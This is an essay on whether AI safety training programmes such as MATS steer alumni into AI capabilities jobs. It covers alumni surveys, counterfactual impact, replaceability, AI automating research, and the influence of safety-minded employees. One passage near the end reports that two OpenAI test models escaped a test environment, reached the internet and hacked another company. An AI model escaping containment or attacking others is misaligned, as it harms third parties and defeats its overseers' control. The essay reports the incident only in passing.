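Job changes can make any single survey out of date, even if everyone responds. One alumnus told the 2024 survey that they were about to pause a PhD and join an Anthropic team that deliberately builds misbehaving models in order to study them. They hoped to do useful safety research and to gain engineering experience at a frontier company, career capital and savings. Apart from the employer, this is a safety job. But the experience would also qualify them for a capabilities job two years later, and a programme that had already counted them under "safety" would miss the move. People also move from capabilities to safety, so a second count could find fewer alumni in capabilities jobs than the first. Ideally, programmes would report the same cohort's jobs after one year and again after three.

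### Looking people up

Public career records solve some of these problems. A researcher can look up someone who never answers surveys, see when they changed jobs, and check again every year. The researcher, rather than the alumni, also decides which jobs count as capabilities work.

The largest attempt so far is *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, which analysed 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former fellows from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI (which specialises in AI governance) and ERA (a research fellowship in Cambridge). About 80% of the alumni appeared to be working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. The researcher called the results "directional" because they had worked quickly, used AI tools to extract the data and judged by eye whether each job counted as safety. The similar figure quoted for MATS is some reassurance, but the two figures are not independent, because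 about a third of the profiles were of MATS fellows.

When a reader asked how many fellows worked at frontier companies and in which roles, the researcher estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at these companies outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. This is one of the few figures that bear directly on capabilities jobs and cover more than one programme. It only approximates the share of fellows in capabilities jobs, because it includes any policy or operations staff who are not on a safety team and leaves out capabilities work at startups and other companies.

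The figure is also an average across very different programmes. Few people who train for government policy work go on to train models, so the technical fellowships probably account for most of the 30. If the 30 were spread evenly, about ten would have come through MATS. If all 30 had, they would make up 14% of its profiles in the dataset. The 10% quoted for MATS lies within that range, so it is plausible but unconfirmed.

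The researcher found alumni through their LinkedIn profiles, so much of the non-response problem remains. The dataset covers an estimated third to half of all alumni. It includes 218 people from MATS, and one commenter pointed out that MATS claimed 446. The dataset therefore covers 49% of MATS alumni, only slightly more than the 46% who answered the 2024 survey. The commenter suspected that the missing alumni were mostly people who had left AI and no longer thought MATS worth listing, though some might be senior safety researchers who had removed it to avoid messages from strangers. An engineer on a capabilities team might leave MATS out for either reason.

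A programme can avoid this by starting from its own list of everyone who took part. Anyone who can't be found is then counted as "unknown" instead of being left out. The organisers of an early AI alignment course at EA Cambridge started from the 342 people they accepted. They estimated from application forms and CVs or LinkedIn profiles that 18 of them (5%) were already working on AI safety, then compared that with how many were doing so later.

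Job titles may not help much with classification. The alumnus who was about to join the Anthropic team gave the new job title as "Member of Technical Staff", which someone on the pretraining team could also have. Anyone tracking this carefully would need to check the person's publications or ask them.

People who return for more training also complicate the count. In the LinkedIn dataset, 11% of fellows did another fellowship afterwards, and at ERA 20% did. MATS has found that about 10% of each of its cohorts had done MATS before. Someone in a second fellowship is still in AI safety in a sense, but has not yet got a job in it. If a programme counts that person as placed, its success rate rises before anyone knows where they will end up. If several programmes count the same person as an alumnus, adding their figures together overstates how many people the field has gained.

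### What other programmes publish

MATS appears to be the only large programme that has published the percentage of its alumni who work on capabilities. No comparable figure has turned up for ARENA, BlueDot, LASR Labs, SPAR, Constellation's Astra fellowship or the Anthropic Fellows Program. Programmes other than MATS usually report successes. For example, ERA's *Alumni outcomes* presents testimonials from twelve fellows who took part between 2022 and 2025, one of whom credits ERA with pushing them to get their research in front of people at frontier companies. Testimonials can show how ERA helped these fellows, but not what its other alumni are doing.

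An evaluation specialist who audited 17 talent programmes in 2026 found that only two published a response rate for the surveys behind their outcome claims. None had decided before a cohort began how it would measure success. The specialist was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes. The audit prompted ML4Good, which runs training camps, to publish an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good gives its response rate and tries to extrapolate to the people who did not reply, which is the right way to handle missing responses. In the same discussion, Kidd said that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis.

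If a programme calculates its success rate properly, the rate sets an upper limit on the share of its alumni who work in capabilities. LASR Labs, a research programme in London, states in its recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. If that covers all its alumni, at most 10% can be doing anything else, including capabilities work. Talos, which prepares people for AI policy careers, gives a success rate of 70% (58 of 83 alumni), so its limit is 30%. The true share in capabilities is probably far lower, since policy fellows rarely have the skills to train frontier models. BlueDot advertises that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define such a role or give the number of graduates. Its limit is therefore 75%, which is too high to be useful.

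Kairos's count of around 80 people in full-time safety roles doesn't give even a ceiling, because it comes without the number of people who took part. The ceiling for LASR Labs depends on what it means by "gone on to work in". An alumnus who spent six months at a safety nonprofit and then joined a pretraining team has, strictly speaking, gone on to work in AI safety. If the 90% includes people like that, it puts no ceiling on the share in capabilities today.

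## What would have happened without the programme or the hire

Some MATS alumni who do capabilities work would have taken capabilities jobs without the programme, and if they had not taken those jobs, the companies would probably have hired other people. So even if a tenth of alumni do capabilities work, MATS did not cause a tenth of each cohort to speed up AI.

### The same person without the programme

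A programme's effect on a fellow is a difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(capabilities job | programme) − P(capabilities job | no programme)

Two programmes can have opposite effects on the number of capabilities workers even if surveys of their alumni give the same result. Suppose each has 100 fellows, ten of whom go into capabilities. The first recruits mathematicians with no plans to work on AI, two of whom would have taken capabilities jobs without the programme, so it adds eight capabilities workers. The second recruits engineers who are already interviewing at AI companies, 25 of whom would have joined capabilities teams without it, so it reduces the number by 15.

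The formula ignores timing, which matters because MATS mostly aims to speed up careers. Kidd says it emphasises "acceleration over conversion", since researchers take a long time to train and many drop out. But a programme that gets people into AI safety a year sooner may also get some people into capabilities a year sooner. If someone joins a pretraining team in 2027 instead of 2028, the formula gives an effect of zero, yet the company gains a year of work. A better measure would compare the expected years in capabilities jobs with and without the programme.

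MATS asked the 63 scholars in its winter 2023–24 cohort what they would most likely have done that winter if MATS did not exist:

- 24% would have done independent alignment research without a mentor.
- 21% would have worked at a technology company, but not on alignment.
- 13% would have done independent alignment research with a mentor.
- 13% would have taken classes.

At face value, at least 37% would have worked on alignment anyway, and about 13 people (21%) would have gone into industry. The 21% is the closest thing to a published estimate of how many would have done capabilities work, but it includes ordinary software jobs. One scholar expected to be doing "a regular software development job". Another would probably have become a research engineer at an AI lab, but admitted this might not have been realistic.

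These answers are weak evidence. They cover one winter, and a person who spends a winter on unmentored research may need a salary by summer. People who have just won a place on an alignment programme also have reason to think of themselves as alignment researchers. The question was about a world without MATS, not one in which a single applicant was rejected. Other programmes might have expanded there, and most mentors said they would have spent more time on their own projects.

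Asking alumni afterwards has similar problems. In MATS's 2024 analysis, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but "possibly" covers a wide range of probabilities. Laura Thomas-Walters, the evaluation specialist who audited 17 programmes, thinks it is more revealing that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend (*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, 2026). People that keen would probably have found their way into alignment research anyway, so MATS's apparent effect on them may come from selecting them well. They were also unlikely to move into capabilities work on their own, so MATS had little chance to steer them away from it.

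### Applicants who just missed out

Thomas-Walters proposes a better way to estimate the effect, a regression discontinuity design. It compares people just above the admission cut-off with people just below it and looks for a jump in outcomes. The design works if the two groups are otherwise nearly the same, and she has some evidence that they are. When a senior researcher reassessed 60 junior AI safety researchers, the two strongest had originally been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". Selection may separate good applicants from bad ones, but it is close to random within a few points of the cut-off.

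Her main outcome is whether someone works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. An evaluator can usually find this out without a survey, and the same search would show who had taken a capabilities job. If 10% of narrowly accepted applicants and 15% of narrowly rejected ones had taken such jobs, the programme would have kept about five in every hundred borderline fellows out of capabilities work.

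None of the 17 programmes has published a comparison of its alumni with rejected applicants, although all of them score applicants and have their contact details. ML4Good has said it will aim to make one for its next cohort. Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail but has not published the results. Kidd does not say whether the investigation followed up rejected applicants.

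MATS is well placed to do it because in summer 2026 it reviewed applications centrally for the first time, and it recorded how long applicants had been involved in AI safety and how closely their ranking of AI risks matched a reference list. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* examines whether such signs of motivation predict which applicants mentors rank. Nobody has yet published whether they predict who later takes a capabilities job, which a worried funder would want to know.

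The main obstacle is sample size. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 430 people on each side of the cut-off to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 5%. MATS takes about 120 fellows per cohort, most of whom are not near the cut-off. Programmes would have to pool their data, as Thomas-Walters suggests, or combine several years of cohorts.

We would learn little about the strongest fellows even from a large study. One person who has selected participants for ML4Good objected that its camps exist mainly for their three best participants, who may have more impact than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points seem right, and they matter for capabilities work too, because these are the people frontier companies most want to hire.

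Some rejected applicants will join another programme, so the comparison would measure the advantage of MATS over the next-best programme. That is useful for deciding on a grant to MATS, but it understates the effect of training programmes as a whole.

### The same job without the alumnus

According to the replaceability argument, an alumnus makes little difference by turning down a capabilities job, because the company has already budgeted for the post and has other candidates. It hires its second choice, losing a few weeks and whatever the first choice would have done better. If the second choice leaves another AI company, that company has to find a replacement too. The chain continues until a company hires from outside the industry or leaves a post empty.

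Let r be the share of the alumnus's contribution that would have happened anyway. If a replacement would have started three months later and been 90% as productive, they would have done 0.75 × 0.9, or about 68%, of the alumnus's first-year work. So r is about 0.7 for that year, even with a replacement who is nearly as good.

There is almost no direct evidence on r. Thomas-Walters found that none of the programmes had published anything on whether employers could have hired someone equally good. The closest evidence she found came from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, which reported 15 headhunting placements of candidates the employer had not otherwise been considering. We cannot infer from those placements how easily a frontier company could fill a job on a pretraining team.

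The companies' growth is consistent with both high and low replaceability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Companies that grow this fast can clearly find plenty of acceptable people. But if a company hires everyone who meets its standard, the second choice gets an offer whether or not the alumnus accepts, so an alumnus who turns down the job leaves the company one person short, and r is close to zero. Replaceability is much more plausible when a company has a fixed number of posts than when it has a fixed standard.

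Replaceability also fails when a post exists only because of a particular person. If a founder decides not to start a company selling training environments, nobody automatically takes their place. A frontier company may build a team around a researcher whose ideas it wants, and drop the project if the researcher declines. Part of Oliver and Christiano's dispute over RLHF was whether the work depended on particular people in this way.

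Selective training programmes also save employers the work of finding good candidates, as one commenter pointed out in the discussion of Thomas-Walters's audit. This helps a company recruiting for capabilities work as much as it helps a safety nonprofit, and it could increase the total number of people hired.

The same reasoning applies to safety jobs. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that research programmes will produce 2,000–2,500 graduates in 2026, while the field is short of senior mentors, experienced operators and grantmakers. If so, a junior safety researcher may be about as replaceable as a junior capabilities engineer. A funder who adjusts for replaceability only when counting the capabilities jobs will overrate the programme.

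### How much one hire speeds up AI

A simple formula gives the speed-up from one capabilities hire:

speed-up = e × q × (1 − r) / N

N is the number of people in the research workforce, and q is how productive the alumnus is compared with the average member. One average worker adds 1/N to the workforce, so the alumnus adds q/N. Multiplying by (1 − r) removes the part that would have happened anyway. The elasticity, e, is the percentage gain in the speed of progress from 1% more research labour, with everything else held fixed.

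The following values are invented. If e = 0.3, q = 2, r = 0.7 and N = 10,000, then:

0.3 × 2 × 0.3 / 10,000 = 0.000018

Progress is 0.0018% faster while the alumnus is in the job. A year has 525,600 minutes, so a year's work makes AI arrive about nine and a half minutes earlier.

There are two reasons to think e is well below 1. Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in research effort by weighting growth in staff and computing by their shares of spending. They cite a 2024 estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. The share could be quite different now, but if it still holds, 1% more staff means about 0.33% more research effort. Researchers also duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) represents this with a parameter λ of at most 1, where 1% more research effort gives λ% faster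 progress. With λ = 0.9, e is about 0.3, and with λ = 0.5 it is about 0.17.

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values. The ranges are also invented.

| Input | Value giving less time | Time gained | Value giving more time | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e, gain from more labour | 0.1 | 3 minutes | 0.6 | 19 minutes |
| q, relative quality | 0.5 | 2 minutes | 5 | 24 minutes |
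| r, share replaced | 0.95 | 1.6 minutes | 0 | 32 minutes |
| N, workforce | 20,000 | 5 minutes | 5,000 | 19 minutes |

Replaceability (r) matters most here, with a twentyfold difference between its extremes. This ranking depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, but r also has the least evidence behind it, whereas anyone can make a decent estimate of N from staff numbers. A year's work gains about four seconds if all four inputs take their lowest-impact values, and about five hours if they all take their highest-impact values.

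Those extremes can mislead, because q and r are related. A very productive hire adds little if the company could have hired someone almost as productive. In the original example, the alumnus does twice the work of an average researcher, and 1.4 of those two units would have been done anyway, so the company gains 0.6. If the alumnus is instead five times as productive as average, but the second choice would have contributed 4.9 units, the company gains only 0.1 and the estimate falls from ten minutes to less than two.

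Some people don't have a close substitute. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer-science students could do better research than Radford. In the formula, such a person has a high q and an r close to zero. For example, if a researcher is ten times as productive as average in a field of 1,000 people and has no replacement, e = 0.3 gives a speed-up of 0.3%. Over three years that comes to about three days, which is close to Christiano's guess about the effect of his work at OpenAI, though these inputs are invented too.

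N in the formula has to be the workforce whose progress is being measured. With N = 10,000 for the whole industry, the ten minutes are the industry's gain. A company with 1,000 researchers would gain ten times as much, but the industry would gain less than the company unless rivals could copy everything the company learned.

Later hires matter less as the workforce grows. Tadepalli cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year. If the whole workforce grew that fast and other inputs stayed the same, a year's work that brings progress forward by ten minutes now would bring it forward by about four minutes next year. A larger workforce would also need less time to make the progress an earlier hire had added, so the earlier hire's ten minutes would shrink too.

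A funder can estimate how far a programme brings AI forward or delays it by multiplying the minutes per hire by the number of capabilities workers the programme added. The harm from each hour has to be estimated separately. The programme for mathematicians added eight workers, so it brings AI forward by about 75 minutes for each year they work. The programme for engineers reduced the number by 15, so it delays AI by nearly two and a half hours a year.

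### When AI systems do the research

The formula assumes that people do the research, which is becoming less accurate. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). Raj's *AI is now building AI* (2026) explains that "led" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close human direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

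*Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (Business Today, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged there is no standard method for such an index and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic rated 378 task categories, weighted by staff time, but published only the totals.

One way to include AI systems is to add them to N. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If each did as much as an average researcher, they would raise N from 10,000 to 40,000 and cut the alumnus's ten minutes to a little over two. If each did a tenth as much, they would raise N to 13,000 and cut the ten minutes to about seven. This method assumes that agents can do any task a person can, which Anthropic's own figures contradict.

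The other way is to keep N as the number of people and ask how automation changes e. Tadepalli's model divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. The tasks complement each other, so doing one very quickly is of limited use if another is holding everything up. Let α be the share of tasks AI can do, L the human workforce, and X the labour AI supplies, measured in researcher-equivalents. While AI labour is plentiful enough for people to concentrate on human-only tasks, the model implies that 1% more human labour raises research output by this percentage:

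(1 − α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ) / [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]

The parameter σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. The table applies the formula to four invented situations.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour relative to human labour | Gain in output from 1% more human labour |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 10 times | 0.96% |
| 90% | 10 times | 0.11% |
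| 90% | 100 times | 0.34% |
| 90% | 1,000 times | 0.69% |

Human labour matters less when AI can do more kinds of task, but more when AI gets cheaper or faster at the tasks it can already do, because the remaining human work becomes the bottleneck. On the figures in Anthropic's index, people remain nearly as important as before if AI can do only the 26% of work that Claude leads, but another person adds very little if AI can do all of the 90%. The lower figure is closer to Tadepalli's definition, since a task that needs close human direction still needs a human. These percentages leave out duplicated effort and the computing used for experiments, both of which would lower e.

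The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. An alumnus who is good at reviewing AI-written code may therefore contribute more than before, while one hired to write routine code may contribute less. Junior hires' contributions could fall the most, because a common first task for a new researcher is reproducing someone else's results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that on a test of reproducing published research, AI systems went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the test 15 months later.

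Limits on computing could reduce e much further. If every useful experiment needs scarce chips, another researcher mostly joins the queue for them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether research labour can substitute for computing. In their baseline model it substitutes easily, but when they allowed for experiments growing along with frontier models, they found almost no substitution. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also describes the evidence on computing as mixed, because it is unclear whether experiments have to keep growing with frontier models. So e could be near zero for an engineer who needs large experiments, and much higher for one who finds ways to learn from small ones.

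AI could also shrink the human workforce. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) describes a scenario sketched by Anthropic in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. If five such companies made up the industry, N would be 500 and, with the other inputs unchanged, a year's work would gain more than three hours. But competition for those 500 jobs would be fierce, and each company would have excellent second choices. If r rose to 0.99, the gain would fall to about six minutes.

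Even if AI sped up AI research in a self-sustaining feedback loop, a company that is ten minutes ahead today would reach every later milestone only ten minutes earlier, with staff and chips held fixed. The difference in capability that ten minutes represents would grow, though, which could matter a great deal in a close race between companies. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. They calculate that it would become so only if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15%, and they put the recent figure at about 9%.

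## What safety-minded staff change inside an AI company

In the main example above, a year of an alumnus's capabilities work brought AI forward by about ten minutes. That estimate covers only the capabilities work. An alumnus who worries about catastrophe might also persuade a team to run another safety test, warn outsiders about a dangerous model, or leave after two years for a safety job. But the alumnus might instead stop worrying, while making the company look more careful than it is.

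People who take the danger from AI seriously hold three positions on safety-minded capabilities staff. Some think each one does harm, because the company gains a good engineer and carries on as before. Others see a benefit, because they expect companies to build powerful AI anyway and would rather have worried people inside when it happens. A third group is neutral, because they think one engineer changes so little either way that a funder can ignore the job in its calculations.

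### What experts advise

For *Anonymous advice*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered especially well informed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should be open to jobs that advance capabilities. Eleven replied. By a rough sorting, four advise against such jobs or are sceptical by default, four think they are often worth taking, and three think it depends on the project or the person.

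One opponent thinks the main effect of capabilities work is currently to "hasten the destruction of everything", and that this far outweighs any good influence on colleagues. Another would accept only jobs at companies that neither push the frontier nor publish their advances. A third argues that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities helps in two ways, by speeding up safety work and slowing capabilities work.

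In one of the most favourable replies, an expert points out that about 6,000 authors attended the NeurIPS conference in 2021, so one more researcher adds only 1/6,000 to that number. This expert expects a larger benefit from having people who worry about AI risk in influential positions throughout the field. Another thinks the risk depends mainly on whether the first two to five companies to build transformative AI can deal with one another in good faith. On this view, a capabilities job is worth taking if the employee can reduce by 1% one company's estimate of the chance that a rival will betray it, but a 0.1% reduction might be too little. Such a change seems very hard to measure.

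The experts with intermediate views mostly want to know more about the job. One distinguishes work on the bottlenecks to general AI, such as making large training runs more efficient, from most academic machine learning. This expert tells students not to worry about their projects.

80,000 Hours chose people it knew to disagree, and half of them didn't reply, so the split among the 11 doesn't show how common each view is. But two replies are particularly useful for thinking about alumni, because they distinguish junior from senior jobs. One expert thinks the skills a junior employee gains probably do more good than the employee's work does harm. Another would take a capabilities job to lobby for safety only if the job were very senior. Most alumni are junior when they first join a company, so on this advice they have a better case for joining to learn than for joining to change the company.

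80,000 Hours has become more cautious about jobs at AI companies. In 2023, it listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance among the advantages of working there, and thought that many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, would do no harm. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which last had a major update in August 2024, still answers "it's complicated" but takes a harder line on most jobs. It recommends some roles in safety research, security and policy. It advises against the rest, including sales and human resources, unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership enough to feel "awesome" about helping it succeed. 80,000 Hours also thinks that building larger models speeds up AI development more than fine-tuning existing ones does.

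80,000 Hours' newer page *What should you do next?* tells people already working at frontier companies that they have rare influence and may soon lose it. This is compatible with the earlier advice, since someone can regret taking a job and still make good use of it.

### A researcher who left a funder for Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith worked for almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead the team that examined the beliefs behind its funding priorities, particularly on AI. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he starts by assuming that an employee strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing. If the company does harm, the employee probably does too, unless their own work counteracts that harm.

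Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is good for the world in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like to be. This is partly because he thinks the AI industry would be worse without it. He acknowledges that this comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. He also thinks a safety-minded person can sometimes do good at a harmful company, and believes some people he knows are doing so.

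Carlsmith's reasoning is less helpful to an engineer on a pretraining team. He can argue that designing Claude's character reduces risk even if the company as a whole increases it. The engineer's work directly advances the capabilities people worry about, so it needs a different justification, either that the company does good overall or that the engineer has some other effect that outweighs the work's contribution to risk.

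### Persuading colleagues

That other effect might be on colleagues. One of the 11 experts calls employees part of the "conscience" of an organisation, and recommends spending at least 95% of working time on doing the job well and the rest, up to two hours in a 40-hour week, on questioning what the company does. The expert argues that criticism is more powerful when it comes from a high performer.

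Capabilities staff may even have an advantage over safety staff in getting colleagues to take their concerns seriously. A commenter in one online debate about these jobs argued that colleagues can easily dismiss a safety researcher's fears as part of the job, but that a worried engineer is harder to ignore. 80,000 Hours says that OpenAI staff who raised concerns about its political activities, in public and in private, obtained meaningful clarifications and commitments. If so, staff can change some of what a company does, though influence over its political activities may not extend to how it trains its models.

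The essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me* advises everyone who asks against joining a frontier company. It argues that someone who wants to steer the company would have to reach an influential position without adopting the company's outlook, push the whole organisation against its financial incentives, and survive the backlash for long enough to make a difference. It also argues that the most reckless company sets the pace for the others. 80,000 Hours is less pessimistic but treats influence as a bonus, and warns that people who argue badly for caution may convince their colleagues that the case for it is weak.

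How much an employee can change probably depends on how much time or money the company would lose. A respected engineer might persuade a team to spend an afternoon on another test. But much more senior people decide whether to delay a model by three months, and they will be thinking about competitors. Even Carlsmith is wary of any hopeful story that requires Anthropic to do the right thing at great cost to its business.

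A new hire's influence also depends on how many safety-minded staff the company already has. Carlsmith takes seriously the objection that Anthropic employs too much of the field's talent, which could lead to groupthink and leave other organisations short of it. The hundredth safety-minded hire at Anthropic will probably change fewer minds than the first at another company. But that first hire would have nobody to back them up, and 80,000 Hours thinks it much better to join a company that at least acknowledges the risks.

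### Taking a post that someone else would have taken

The commenter who preferred worried engineers also argued that companies will fill these jobs anyway, often with people who don't care about catastrophe. The commenter added that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge over time, so it is better to have safety-minded people on the staff, even in capabilities jobs. The first argument depends on the company being able to fill the post about as well without the alumnus, and there is little evidence either way.

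It also requires the alumnus to do more for safety than the replacement would, without doing more for capabilities. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* accepts that an engineer may be no better at the job than the next candidate, but its author wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on the engineer not being too good at it.

This argument also conflicts with the previous one. An engineer whose excellent work persuades colleagues also speeds the company up through that work. A mediocre engineer does less harm but has little influence. The alumnus can be both influential and harmless only if the replacement would also have been an excellent engineer, but one indifferent to safety.

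The expert who stressed good faith between companies mentions another possible benefit. A safety-minded researcher with an idea that would bring general AI forward by six months could decide not to tell their employer, while an unconcerned researcher would have no reason to keep quiet. Six months is about 26,000 times as long as ten minutes, so one such decision could outweigh a great many ordinary jobs. But hardly anyone will ever have an idea like that, and someone else may soon think of it too.

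Others object to reasoning about one person at a time. The expert who fears the destruction of everything thinks that conscientious people could send a message by collectively refusing capabilities work, and that each person who accepts it weakens the message. One engineer can reasonably say that their choice won't decide whether a boycott succeeds. That argument is weaker for a programme with hundreds of alumni, because its advice affects many decisions at once.

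### Seeing danger early and reporting it

Outsiders know little about models that companies use internally before release. A capabilities engineer may see a worrying result before the company's safety team does, and could report it to managers, a regulator or the press.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me* gives three reasons to doubt that a new hire would be much use as a whistleblower:

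- Companies are likely to reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, some of whom already say privately that they would speak up.
- A known whistleblower will probably lose access to sensitive work, so each person gets about one chance.
- The danger may grow gradually, with no single piece of evidence that would convince outsiders, and someone who waits for better proof may wait too long.

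Companies can also use money to discourage people from speaking up. Until May 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. It stopped after a public outcry.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a test environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Perhaps OpenAI was more willing to disclose this because so many employees might have talked. If so, potential whistleblowers can be useful even if they never report anything. But the incident would have been hard to hide anyway, because the victim was another company.

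Staff can also inform the public less dramatically, by explaining how AI development works. Before starting at Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed with the company that it would have to approve only what he publishes about his own work there. He can write about AI more generally if he makes clear that he is speaking for himself. He was already a well-known writer when he negotiated these terms, so a recent graduate of a training programme may find them harder to get.

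### Gaining skills and moving to safety later

MATS used to count alumni in industry as successes if they were gaining skills for a later safety job. That standard depends on them eventually taking such a job. The case for the skills themselves is fairly good. 80,000 Hours thinks that for many people, experience at a frontier company is among the best preparation for AI safety work. The expert who favours early-career capabilities jobs agrees, but warns about people who keep getting promoted and never move into safety work.

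Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nobody who shares his view of the danger should join the people pushing the frontier forward in the most dangerous ways, whether to build a career or to influence the company. He estimated that only hundreds of people, or perhaps a few thousand, do this work directly, and said that people who need experience with AI can get it in plenty of other places. He doesn't object to someone joining a company to do safety work, provided they have checked that it really is safety work.

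His estimate also weakens the comparison with NeurIPS. If 1,000 people do the work that matters, one more adds 1/1,000, six times as much as 1/6,000. That is still a small fraction, but Mowshowitz's objection would hold even if it were smaller, because he thinks the work itself is wrong.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me* doubts that people learn much at these companies. Hiring standards are so high that anyone who gets a machine-learning research job there can probably already do good research elsewhere. Staff turnover is also high, and mentoring is scarce. This objection seems stronger for research than for engineering. Few places outside the frontier companies could teach someone to run a training job on tens of thousands of chips, although few safety jobs require that skill.

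The number of people who return to safety work matters most. Suppose ten alumni take capabilities jobs, all intending to move to safety after two years. The following figures are invented and cover ten years.

| Alumni who move after two years | Years of capabilities work | Years of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 36 | 64 |
| 3 of 10 | 76 | 24 |
| 1 of 10 | 92 | 8 |

No training programme appears to have published this return rate. 80,000 Hours names two former OpenAI employees who went on to influential jobs elsewhere. Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance work, is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Their careers show that time at a frontier company can lead to useful work outside it. But Leung worked on governance and Kokotajlo on policy research, so their careers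 are weak evidence about whether pretraining engineers come back.

### Salary, equity and colleagues

People might not come back because they no longer want to. One expert imagines someone who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, makes friends there, comes to admire the technology, and ends up agreeing that the risk is overblown, without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. Another expert observes that people at companies doing capabilities work tend to "have or develop" the view that alignment will be fairly easy. It is unclear from this wording how much of the pattern comes from people changing their views and how much from optimists being more willing to apply.

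An employee who sees how the models behave may have good reason to become less worried about AI risk, or more. Carlsmith plans to keep talking to people with different views, but he does not rule out learning things that bring him closer to his colleagues' views. He published detailed views on AI risk before he joined, so others can compare those with what he writes later.

The influence of money is easier to see than the influence of friendships. Frontier companies pay well, often partly in shares, and on terms that reward people for staying. 80,000 Hours reports that some employees stay longer than they think they should. It recommends keeping enough savings to quit and having friends whose incomes don't depend on the company.

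Carlsmith decided to accept equity in Anthropic for now. In the comments on his essay, one reader objected that someone who helps evaluate Claude should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that training ought to stop. An Anthropic employee replied that they could hardly remember thinking about their shares when arguing for something costly to the company. Another reader answered that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed, but thought their colleagues and their secure, high-status job biased them far more than the shares did. If that is right, turning down equity would remove only a small part of the bias.

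Equity can also pay for safety work. According to an Anthropic employee in the same discussion, the company matches relatively early employees' donations of shares at three to one, on up to half of their equity, and later employees' donations at one to one, on up to a quarter. An early employee who gave $100,000 of shares would direct $400,000 to charity. That would cover about 11 MATS fellows at the programme's 2024 estimate of $35,000 each, excluding staff time. Employees can choose other charities, though, and donors who hold shares have more to give if the company does well.

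### Lending the company a good name

When people known for worrying about AI join a company, others may conclude that the company is safe. Carlsmith wrote his essay partly to prevent this. He says he is more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors, but he also says that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing or contributing to human extinction, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. Most alumni don't publish an essay like this when they change jobs, and even if they did, most people who notice the job wouldn't read it.

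Critics have made a similar argument about 80,000 Hours' job board. One wrote to its staff in 2023, complaining that the board listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety, including IT support and general software engineering, without warning applicants about the companies' records. 80,000 Hours removed one of the listings. In February 2024 a staff member defended the rest, saying that even non-safety jobs at these companies could be the best next step for some readers.

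After OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements became public, another critic urged 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board entirely, arguing that the listings gave a reckless company free recruitment and made it look more respectable. The person who runs the board replied that a listing was not an endorsement, and that the board now included only OpenAI's security jobs and direct safety work. Others doubted that readers would see the listings that way. One commenter thought disclaimers might even make a job look better, because readers would assume 80,000 Hours had a very good reason to list it. They also said that anyone suited to safety work at OpenAI had surely heard of the company already.

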